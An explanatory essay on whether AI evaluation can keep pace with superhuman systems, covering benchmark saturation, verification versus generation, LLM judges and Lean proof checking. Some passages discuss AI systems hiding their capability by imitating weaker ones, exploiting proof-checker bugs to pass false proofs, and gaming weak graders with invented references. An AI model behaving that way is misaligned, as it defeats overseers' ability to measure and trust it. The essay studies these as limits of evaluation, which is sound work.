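# Can evaluation keep pace with AI systems that surpass humans?

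## Why might evaluation fall behind, and what would keeping pace require?

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it does what people want from it. The usual tool is a benchmark, which consists of a fixed set of tasks, a rule for marking the answers, and a score for comparing systems. Until recently, the standard came from human experts. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen gives the example of fraud detection, where developers called a model good if it matched professional fraud analysts. Developers could also have the analysts label a batch of transactions once, then mark every new model against those labels.

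Scoring a model against experts' answers works as long as the experts are better than the model. A developer wants to know how often a model agrees with the ground truth, the correct answer to each question, but usually has only human annotations. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that the field treats these annotations as the ground truth. A model is therefore marked wrong whenever it is right and the annotators are wrong. This hardly mattered while models made far more mistakes than annotators did.

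Whether evaluation keeps pace matters more now because AI systems passed documented expert baselines on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes these results, which include graduate-level science questions. Progress is uneven across tasks, so "superhuman" should mean better at a stated task than the best human experts, with no claim about other tasks. By this definition, a chess engine is superhuman at chess even though it cannot write a letter.

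Huyen compares evaluators in this position to a student who has to mark the teacher's solution. Most people can tell when a first grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral mathematics. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls the problem existential for benchmarking.

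### The breakdown thesis

The breakdown thesis is the claim that evaluation stops being informative once AI systems surpass the people who evaluate them. As an argument it runs like this:

1. A score carries information about quality only if the evaluator (whoever or whatever assigns the score) can tell better outputs from worse ones.
2. The evaluator is, in the end, a person, or an answer key that a person wrote.
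3. People's ability to tell better outputs from worse is roughly fixed.
4. Once AI systems outperform people, the differences between their outputs pass beyond that ability.

So scores stop tracking quality. The second premise usually goes unstated, which is a pity, since a good deal hangs on it.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which current benchmarking can no longer measure significant improvement. In this regime, people cannot do at least one of four things: reliably write questions hard enough for the best models, confirm a proposed reference answer, assess a whole answer, or tell a hard question from an ambiguous one. As evidence, the paper cites how quickly models reach high scores on mathematics benchmarks. Models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems,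 but xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the newly released 2025 problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition.

These figures show that models are outgrowing existing tests, not that people are losing the ability to evaluate them. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of evaluation researchers, counts a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the maximum. By its index, 29 of 60 common language-model benchmarks show high or very high saturation. But if a model scores 98% against a correct answer key, the result is clear and the remedy is a harder test. The breakdown thesis also requires that nobody will be able to write that test or mark the answers.

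Nobody in this debate seems to reject the first premise. The replies go after the other three.

One reply is that people may still be able to judge superhuman output, because checking an answer can take much less skill than producing one. For example, someone who could never find the factors of a large number can still check proposed factors by multiplying them. If many tasks are like this, systems can become far better than people at producing answers while people can still comfortably check them.

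Another reply is that people need not judge an AI system's output, because its real-world results can be measured instead. In an example from Huyen, an AI system schedules computing work to save energy. An electricity meter can measure how well the schedule works, so nobody has to judge it by how good it looks.

The premise that human ability is fixed can also be disputed. It may hold for people working unaided, but people who use software, or AI systems that point out each other's mistakes, might get better at judging AI systems as those systems improve.

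The remaining reply is to divide the judgment into parts that people can check with the abilities they already have. Someone who cannot follow a fifty-page proof may still be able to confirm that one step follows from the step before. Marro and colleagues base their own method on this. A critic model that objects to an answer has to identify a specific, local error, such as a lemma that has a counterexample. If a panel of AI judges disagrees about the objection, a person rules on that error alone. An answer is wrong if an objection to it is upheld, but an answer that survives scrutiny has not been shown to be right. They tested the method in mathematics on eight models, and the scores correlated with those from human-designed benchmarks. The ranking also held when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. These results are encouraging, but agreement with human-designed benchmarks supports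 the method only in the range where those benchmarks still work.

### The old recipe for benchmarks

Evaluation may fall behind partly because of the kind of test people have chosen to write. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a May newsletter from a research organisation that builds benchmarks, describes the classic design. The tasks are text only, take an expert at most several hours, are easy to grade, and are ones on which human experts outperform models. Epoch AI calls this design obsolete because models have caught up with it. The prime example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that lasted unusually long but is now saturated, as are many of the classic tests in mathematics and coding.

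The proposed remedy is to drop one constraint on test tasks at a time. Epoch AI's staff dropped the text-only constraint and made a test from a flat-pack furniture kit. They labelled the parts, gave models the manual, and asked in which step each part first appears. The top models scored around 40% on a task that people seemed to finish in well under half an hour. Dropping the requirement that tasks be short allows for long runs of a strategy card game, or software projects on the scale of a C compiler that works as well as existing ones.

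Neither change answers the breakdown thesis. Both move the contest to ground where people are still ahead, and that ground shrinks.

The other two ingredients, easy grading and expert superiority, matter more here. Giving up easy grading means using the institutions through which people already judge each other. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they applied to the human contestants, and the process went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was. Giving up expert superiority means setting tasks above the human level from the start, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, or optimisation tasks where scores can keep rising past the human baseline. Setting such tasks directly contradicts the thesis, at least where a machine can do the marking.

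All of this takes more time and money than the older approach did, but that doesn't mean there is less to measure. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed* talks of a golden age of benchmarking, because weak models left benchmarks little to reveal. Benchmarks may be answering a smaller share of the interesting questions even as they reveal more in total.

### What a coarse judge cannot see

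The first premise can be stated formally. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) models an evaluator as a partition, which divides everything the evaluator might encounter into classes of items it cannot tell apart. P(x) is what the evaluator perceives when it looks at output x. Its verdict is computed from that perception, so it has the form g(P(x)) for some function g. If P(x) = P(y), then g(P(x)) = g(P(y)), and the two outputs get the same verdict. A better rubric or more care cannot change this, because both affect only g, and the distinction between x and y is already lost in P.

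According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), Thonet and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers out of ten on a benchmark called ELITR-Bench, and comparison with human reference scores showed that its scores separated only three levels of quality (1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10). If a lab used a judge with these limits to grade five successive systems whose true quality was 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, the judge would detect the improvement from 4 to 6 but give the last four systems the same grade. The grades would therefore show no progress after the second system, even though quality kept rising.

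Adding judges helps only if a new judge can distinguish cases that the others treat as the same. Five copies of the three-grade judge still distinguish only three grades, but pairing that judge with one who can only tell 8 and above from 7 and below adds a fourth. Mahran gives the example of worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possibilities. A judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish ten classes, and one who reads only the reasoning can distinguish two. Together they can distinguish all twenty, though neither is sharper in general. Mahran expects most pairs of agents to be like this, with each able to make distinctions the other misses. The same is probably true of people and AI systems, in which case an AI system would surpass its evaluator at some distinctions and not at others.

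The theory has three limits. It concerns the ability to draw distinctions, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. It treats perception as exact, although Mahran acknowledges that real discrimination is noisy and graded. It also supports only the first premise. Whether human perception is too coarse to judge superhuman work is an empirical question that the lemma does not settle.

A noisy judge can still be used to compare two systems, even if it is nearly useless for deciding whether one particular output is good. If a judge picks the better of two outputs 55% of the time, about 400 independent comparisons would put that rate two standard errors above chance, which is enough to say which system is better.

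### Four jobs for an evaluation

People use evaluations for at least four purposes, which they often confuse: ranking systems, certifying a single output, showing that a system cannot do something, and detecting intentional deception. A method may keep pace on one of these and fail on another, so a claim that evaluation keeps pace means little unless it specifies the purpose.

Ranking models demands less of a test than other uses of evaluation do. Hardt reports that in image recognition, models' accuracy changes from one dataset to another but their order mostly stays the same. He adds that this stability does not extend to the many-task benchmarks for language models. Ranking can still work after models have saturated a test. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave AI judges only records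 of correctly solved tasks, so every model had the same perfect score. By comparing how pairs of models had reached their answers, the judges predicted ability on harder tasks with about a fifth of the squared error of a guess based on earlier models' average. The method faltered on a new kind of model, as judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

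Random errors in judging average out over many comparisons, but systematic errors do not. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that these can reverse a ranking. In a simple example, a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 of the rest, for a true score of 85, while model B gets the 80 plus 15 of the rest, for 95. When both are marked against the judge's answers, A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 85. The thesis predicts that scores will stop tracking quality, but here the worse model scores higher. A full reversal like this requires two-option questions and models that are right wherever the judge is, but with a real judge that was 79% accurate on a four-option test, the order of the top ten models was still badly scrambled. Without further assumptions,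 even a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can reliably rank only models more than 30 percentage points apart. A small set of true answers can correct the bias, but if the judge is no more accurate than the model being tested, using its judgments at best halves the number of true answers needed.

To certify a single output, an evaluator needs a check that applies to that output. A medical system's ranking, for example, is weak evidence that a particular patient's diagnosis is correct. Evaluators can sometimes find errors without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent boards. At least one valuation had to be wrong, and an evaluator could see that without any skill at chess. Such checks can reveal errors but can't show that an output is correct,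 because a system can be consistently wrong.

Showing that a system cannot do something is harder still, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) often require it. Passing a test shows the least a system can do, not the most. Failing one suggests a limit on the system's ability only if the system was trying, and only under the conditions of the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) adds that testing before release cannot establish the limits of what a system will do if it can improve during use. Mahran notes that a pass looks the same whether the judge is adequate or too coarse for the task.

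Even an accurate evaluator is not enough when a system deceives intentionally. Mahran shows that if a capable system exactly imitates a weaker one, no one observing only its behaviour can tell the two apart, however finely they measure it. An evaluator could rank honest systems without error and certify their outputs one by one, and still have no way to detect the imitation.

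## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

The idea that checking takes less skill than producing has a precise form in computer science. It starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Someone with no better method than trying the primes in order would need 24 divisions to reach the first that works, 89. Someone given 89 can confirm the answer with one division, because 8,633 ÷ 89 = 97. Here 89 is a witness, which is extra information supplied with an answer that makes the answer quick to check.

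The advantage of checking a number's factors over finding them grows with the size of the number. For a 40-digit number with two 20-digit factors, trial division can take around 10^20 steps, while multiplying the factors by the schoolbook method takes about 400 single-digit multiplications. Better search methods narrow this gap but don't close it.

### Problems with short witnesses

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that a computer can check quickly. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a checking program V such that the answer for input x is "yes" exactly when V accepts x together with some witness w. The length of w and the running time of V must grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

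P is the class of problems that a computer can solve within the same kind of time limit without a witness. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, and it is still open.

If P equals NP, a computer that can check witnesses quickly can also find answers quickly, in this generous sense of the word. If the classes differ, then for some problems the time needed to find an answer outgrows every fixed power of the input's length, while the time needed to check one does not. Even then, we wouldn't know how large the gap is or how many everyday tasks have one. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, Scott Aaronson treats the question as the flagship for a huge class of questions about what computers can feasibly do, and says computer scientists chose it partly for convenience and partly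 out of tradition.

Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is much stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. The standard example was 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "a or b or not c". An assignment that works is called a witness, and checking it takes one pass through the list. Finding one by brute force can mean trying all 2^n assignments, about 10^30 when n is 100. ETH held that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

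ETH is false. OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed with another, which an internal Claude model discovered. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's size. The exponent is n times a factor that shrinks towards zero, so no constant c satisfies the hypothesis. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden by the O, it is still 0.75 when n is 2^64.

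So the gap between solving and checking 3-SAT is smaller than many had assumed, but nobody has closed it. Fortnow points out that the algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best methods for it still take roughly 2^n steps. Many hardness results for other problems assumed ETH and have lost that support, although they may still be true. In practice nothing has changed yet. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm falls back on exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input larger than that.

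Solving 3-SAT now takes less computation in theory, but checking a proposed assignment takes exactly as much as before, so evaluators can still mark answers as easily as they could in September 2026. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has itself become easier to check. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted proofs written for simplicity, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one a month later.

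### A program that halts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP may be a poor guide to tasks in general. NP is, by definition, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. An intuition based on NP therefore supports only the claim that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy, which Wentworth calls "a less impressive claim".

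His counterexample is about programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Writing one is easy, since it can just print a word and stop. Checking whether a given program halts is harder, because no algorithm can do this correctly for every program.

Several commenters objected that this compares two different kinds of task. The writer has to find one instance, while the verifier has to decide every instance, including programs that nobody would submit in good faith. Anyone can see that a program halts if it has no loops or recursive calls. A writer who knows why a more complicated program halts can write down the reason, which gives the verifier a witness.

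One commenter generalized the point. For a single yes-or-no question and any sound proof system, checking cannot be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and solve the question from scratch. This is correct, but it is little help to an evaluator who cannot solve the question, which is the situation the breakdown thesis describes.

### Sending unclear work back

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition comes from ordinary experience, not from NP. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. He compared the halting problem to measuring a pile of sand. If someone asks for a pile more than six inches tall, a twelve-inch pile will do. A pile of 6.0000001 inches would be very hard to measure, but the person who asked for it can request a taller one. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one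 that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and halts only if it finds one.

This means the evaluator no longer has to judge every possible submission, only recognise some of the good ones. They will reject correct work that they cannot follow, which matters little when clear solutions are plentiful. But if the best superhuman answers are all unclear, a strict evaluator will accept only second-best ones.

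Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from having to handle any input, especially when someone is searching for inputs that will fool the evaluator. He also thought the everyday examples were a biased sample because people outsource the kinds of work they can check. He argued that reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If they were executed for missing an error, he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review. He added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

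Christiano replied that with such a penalty for errors, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Delegation needs a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not certainty. He conceded that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because a defender has to check everywhere an attacker could have hidden a flaw. But AI systems could help the defender by finding vulnerabilities, which is extremely hard, while confirming a correct report of one is usually easy. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

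Wentworth said that he would usually expect not to notice such cases if they existed, and that even someone looking straight at one would have trouble recognizing it with confidence. The lack of known examples is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking for examples in obfuscated code contests, and cited unreliable juries as indirect evidence that ordinary people can fail to verify one lawyer's correct objection to another's case. A third commenter doubted the jury example because jurors may misunderstand or ignore the criteria.

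In his final reply, Christiano said that the question can be studied by experiment. People can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and they can try to build hard cases. They can also work in areas where the truth eventually becomes known. For example, if Alice cannot explain a vulnerability convincingly, she can demonstrate it by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found them relatively easy for laypeople to recognise once someone had pointed out the trick.

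Wentworth is right about flaws that people happen to find, because a list of confirmed flaws can't include any that people failed to confirm. But his point is much weaker when people plant the flaws, because whoever planted them knows they are there. If reviewers who are given a correct explanation confirm 95 of 100 planted flaws, that is evidence that they can confirm flaws of that kind. It is still unclear whether the flaws people can plant resemble those in a stronger system's work.

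Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, is a well-known natural case from mathematics. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood produced a map on which its argument fails. The error was hard to notice but easy to confirm with the map in hand. The case fits Christiano's picture, although for those eleven years the proof would have looked just like a correct one.

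### "There is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

Another commenter raised a problem that Christiano's argument leaves open. If an AI system keeps pointing out flaws in code and people keep fixing them, it isn't clear when they can stop. They want to know that the code does exactly what they intended, and no number of confirmed flaws will establish that.

One example proves that a flaw exists, but the claim that there is no flaw covers every place where one might be. 3-SAT has the same asymmetry. A single assignment can prove that a formula has a solution, but for formulas with no solution, no known kind of proof is always short. Co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and one commenter placed the question of whether a plan is free of hidden messages closer to co-NP than to NP.

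A claim that something does not exist can sometimes have a short proof that is easy to check. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) observes that proving that no solution exists is typically harder than proving that one does, but he describes exceptions, such as the claim that a number is prime, which means it has no smaller factors except 1.

The number 5 can serve as a witness that 97 is prime. Dividing 5^96 by 97 leaves a remainder of 1, while 5^48 and 5^32 leave remainders of 96 and 35. Since 2 and 3 are the only primes that divide 96, these results imply that the powers of 5 leave 96 different remainders when divided by 97, which would be impossible if 97 had a factor other than 1 and itself. Three calculations therefore replace a search through all the possible divisors. This saves no work for a number as small as 97, but it saves a great deal for a number with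 hundreds of digits. Together with a similar witness for 89, the factorization 8,633 = 89 × 97 even proves an absence claim, that 8,633 has no factor between 2 and 80.

Cook also mentions optimisation problems whose solutions come with a proof that nothing better exists. Suppose the task is to make x + y as large as possible while x + 2y is at most 4 and 2x + y is at most 5. Someone proposes x = 2 and y = 1, for a total of 3. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so no solution can beat 3. A phone could verify such an answer even if finding it took a large computer.

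In both examples, a theorem lets the evaluator replace an exhaustive search with a short calculation. Without such a theorem, a flaw may remain even if the evaluator's search so far has found none.

### Four harder cases

A commenter on Wentworth's post proposed semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes, as a better example than halting programs. Making one takes a single multiplication, but recognising one from the number alone is very hard, since it seems to require factoring. Whoever made the number has the factors and can share them. The difficulty comes entirely from not having those factors, so an evaluator who sets the terms should insist on getting them.

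Checking an answer is harder in chess. A move is best if no other move leads to a better result, whatever the opponent replies, so a proof has to cover the possible replies at every turn. If the defender always has thirty legal moves, a full proof of mate in two has to cover 30 defences, which a patient person can check. A proof of mate in five has to cover 30^4, or 810,000, lines of play. For a quiet move in the middle of a game, the proof would be far too large for anyone to write out. It is often easier to show that a move is bad, because one strong reply may be enough. A club player can therefore confirm some of an engine's criticisms of a move without being able to confirm that the engine's own choice is best.

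In code security, it is much harder to show that there are no vulnerabilities than to show that one exists. A working attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs and never show that there are none. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Dan Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, objects to people who use Dijkstra's line to rank informal reasoning above testing. The objection is fair, because a person reasoning informally about code can also overlook a case. A formal proof can cover every input at once, provided that someone has correctly stated what the code should do.

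Christiano's point about confirming flaws covers only correct reports. Bruce Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* discusses an Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. Security contractors' severity ratings agreed with the model's 89% of the time. Schneier calls this impressive but incomplete, because independent researchers have found that similar models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible but false ones in code that is already correct. If one report in twenty is real and each takes an hour to check, a reviewer spends twenty hours for every real bug. Requiring a working attack with each report would sharply reduce that time, since a machine can run the attack, but it would also discard real flaws that the model couldn't exploit.

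A philosophical argument may have no decisive check. One example is the argument that everything that begins to exist has a cause, the universe began to exist, and so the universe has a cause. Most readers can see within a minute that the conclusion follows from the premises. An invalid argument is also easy to expose by giving another of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion. The dispute is over whether the premises are true, and an objection to them may take as much judgment to assess as the argument did. An evaluator who can catch bad logic in a superhuman philosopher's work may still not know whether the conclusion is right.

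### Easier is not the same as easy

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which describes the household goods around him. If he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would expect to find flaws he had never noticed and would pay to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. In a later comment he gave the example of a badly arranged desk. He unconsciously adjusts his neck to see the screen, so when his neck hurts later, the cause isn't obvious.

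He also argued that most real problems lie outside NP. For example, he cannot write a formal test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. Given a supposed proof that it was, he could not tell whether the proof rested on the right assumptions about those values. One reply was that choosing a refrigerator is not a formal problem, which I think explains the difficulty better than complexity theory can. If he could write a function that scored each refrigerator correctly, he could easily choose by scoring them all and taking the highest.

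In another reply, a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* accused Wentworth of attacking the wrong claim. Christiano's slogan is that verification is easier than generation, and Wentworth had argued that verification is not easy. On this view, unnoticed faults in a refrigerator count against the slogan only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Responding to a related criticism, Wentworth said that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they cannot verify it.

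Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. The decision to delegate a task depends on how the result compares with what the person delegating it could do. Someone who could never build a refrigerator does well to buy one, even if it has faults. Evaluation, however, depends on how good the checking is in absolute terms. Someone can be far better at judging bridges than at building them and still approve one that falls down. The breakdown thesis is about this absolute level, so the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one cannot refute it alone.

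### What AI learns when answers are easy to check

Ease of checking also affects which abilities AI systems acquire. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposed that the ease with which developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can verify its answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A reliable check can supply that reward. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

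1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond marking them right or wrong.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. A computer can quickly test whether a proposed arrangement fits, and the size of the outer hexagon gives a score. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems like this by proposing candidates, scoring them and building on the best. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

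He does not claim that checking is always easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose and years to test. But one of his examples of easy checking is weaker than it looks. He says any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that photographs load, but cannot verify the absence claim that no stranger can read their messages.

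"Proportional" is also too exact for the evidence, since Wei offers no scale for either quantity. His main support is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks and can't show how far AI lags on them. The reasoning about training is stronger than the benchmark record, and the ETH refutation fits it, since software can check a formal proof step by step.

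If Wei is right, AI will have what he calls a jagged edge, with much greater ability on verifiable tasks. This would partly help evaluators, because AI would become superhuman first where checks are strong, and people would stay ahead longest on the tasks where they most need greater ability than the AI to judge its results.

That comfort depends on skills not transferring beyond the domains in which they were trained. A model that learns to reason from mathematics and programming may apply some of that ability to legal strategy or philosophy, where no comparable check exists. It could then surpass people at a task nobody could train it on directly, and nobody would have a good way to measure by how much.

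Developers can also train a model on a hard-to-verify task using a poor check, but then Wei's fourth property fails. Suppose graders have no time to look up an essay's references, so they reward essays that seem well researched. A model can raise its score by doing better research or by inventing more convincing references, and the graders can't tell which it did. More training may then widen the gap between the scores and the essays' actual quality.

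Wei suggests doing some of the checking work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases spares a reviewer from reading every line of a program. Someone still has to write the key or choose the tests. In Wei's own example, a list of famous Dutch footballers helps, but some answers have to be checked by hand because a correct name may not be on the list.

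## How well do automatic checks work beyond human ability?

Mathematicians can use a proof checker, a program that confirms every step of a proof written in a formal language. It doesn't need an answer key, and nobody has to choose test cases. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

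### How a proof checker works

A formal proof begins with definitions and rules simple enough for a program to apply mechanically. Take the claim that 2 + 2 = 4. Each whole number is either 0 or the successor of another number, written S, so 2 is S(S(0)) and 4 is S(S(S(S(0)))). Addition has two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). The proof takes three steps:

1. 2 + S(S(0)) = S(2 + S(0)), by the rule for successors.
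2. S(2 + S(0)) = S(S(2 + 0)), by the same rule.
3. S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)), by the rule for 0, and S(S(2)) is 4.

The checker compares each line of the proof with the rules and rejects the proof if any line breaks one. It can do this without any information about the proof's overall strategy.

Nobody writes research mathematics in the small steps that a proof checker needs. A mathematician or an AI model writes larger steps, and other programs expand them. Those programs can be complicated and even faulty, because they only propose steps. A proof counts only if it passes the kernel, a small core program that checks it. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it independently.

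The checker compares a step that no mathematician would have thought of with the same rules as a step from a textbook, so its verdict doesn't depend on how clever the prover was. The breakdown thesis rests on the assumption that the evaluator is ultimately a person or a person's answer key. Here people wrote the rules, but they didn't have to foresee or follow the proofs.

Automatic checks can verify proofs that are too long for a person to read in practice, such as a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported in September that an internal Anthropic model had completed the proof. The code has 13 million lines, which would take 150 days to read at one line a second without sleep. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog, checked it by computer. His own machine ran out of memory, but he succeeded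 on one that Anthropic lent him, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The kernel is still software, so it can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. A prover's cleverness matters here because a prover that finds such a bug could use it to get a false proof accepted. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

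The usual protection against a bug in a proof checker is to run several independent checkers, in the hope that they don't share it. Breitner went further and built con-leche, a checker that has a proof that it never accepts a false statement. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### Proving the right statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant.

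Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a plausible two-line version in Lean that leaves out the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because anyone who tried to prove the statement would fail.

Making a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone wants to state the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They write that for infinitely many primes p there is a different prime q with q − p at most 2. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 7 = 0. The prime q = 2 therefore works for every odd p. A beginner could prove this version in a few lines, and the checker would rightly accept the proof.

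An expert can often rule out such mistakes quickly, because a statement may be much shorter than its proof. Among other results, OpenAI reported this October that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, Mathlib. OpenAI's paper is 199 pages long.

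People have more to check when the library lacks the definitions. Xena discusses a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem relies on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

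He thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does help rule out some mistakes. If the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and unprovable. But if the code defined "simple group" too narrowly, the theorem would be easier to prove, so the proof doesn't help rule out that mistake.

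As Taylor explains, any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now use it to verify their own papers by formalizing them. But AI also produces definitions faster than people can read them, and a wrong definition in a shared library affects every statement built on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

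### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 the model had attempted. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

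About 45% of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released came with some Lean code. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code.

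The fact that all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code is weak evidence of Lean's value. If withdrawals had nothing to do with formalization, three independently withdrawn papers would all lack Lean code about 17% of the time (0.55^3). These three failed because of the same mistake, so they are better treated as one case, and a single random paper would lack Lean code 55% of the time.

There may also be a selection effect, because if the model tried to formalize a faulty paper, it would get stuck and the paper would end up in the unformalized group. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Leech and colleagues counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they call normal for frontier mathematics.

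The better reason to trust the formalized results is that we know how the check works. A wrong sign produces a step that matches no rule, so Lean's kernel rejects it however convincing the surrounding prose is. Formal checking matters more when papers depend on each other. For instance, OpenAI's solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers relies on two other new results from the same release. An error in an informal proof can spread unnoticed through papers like these, whereas Lean records any unproved assumption in a formal proof.

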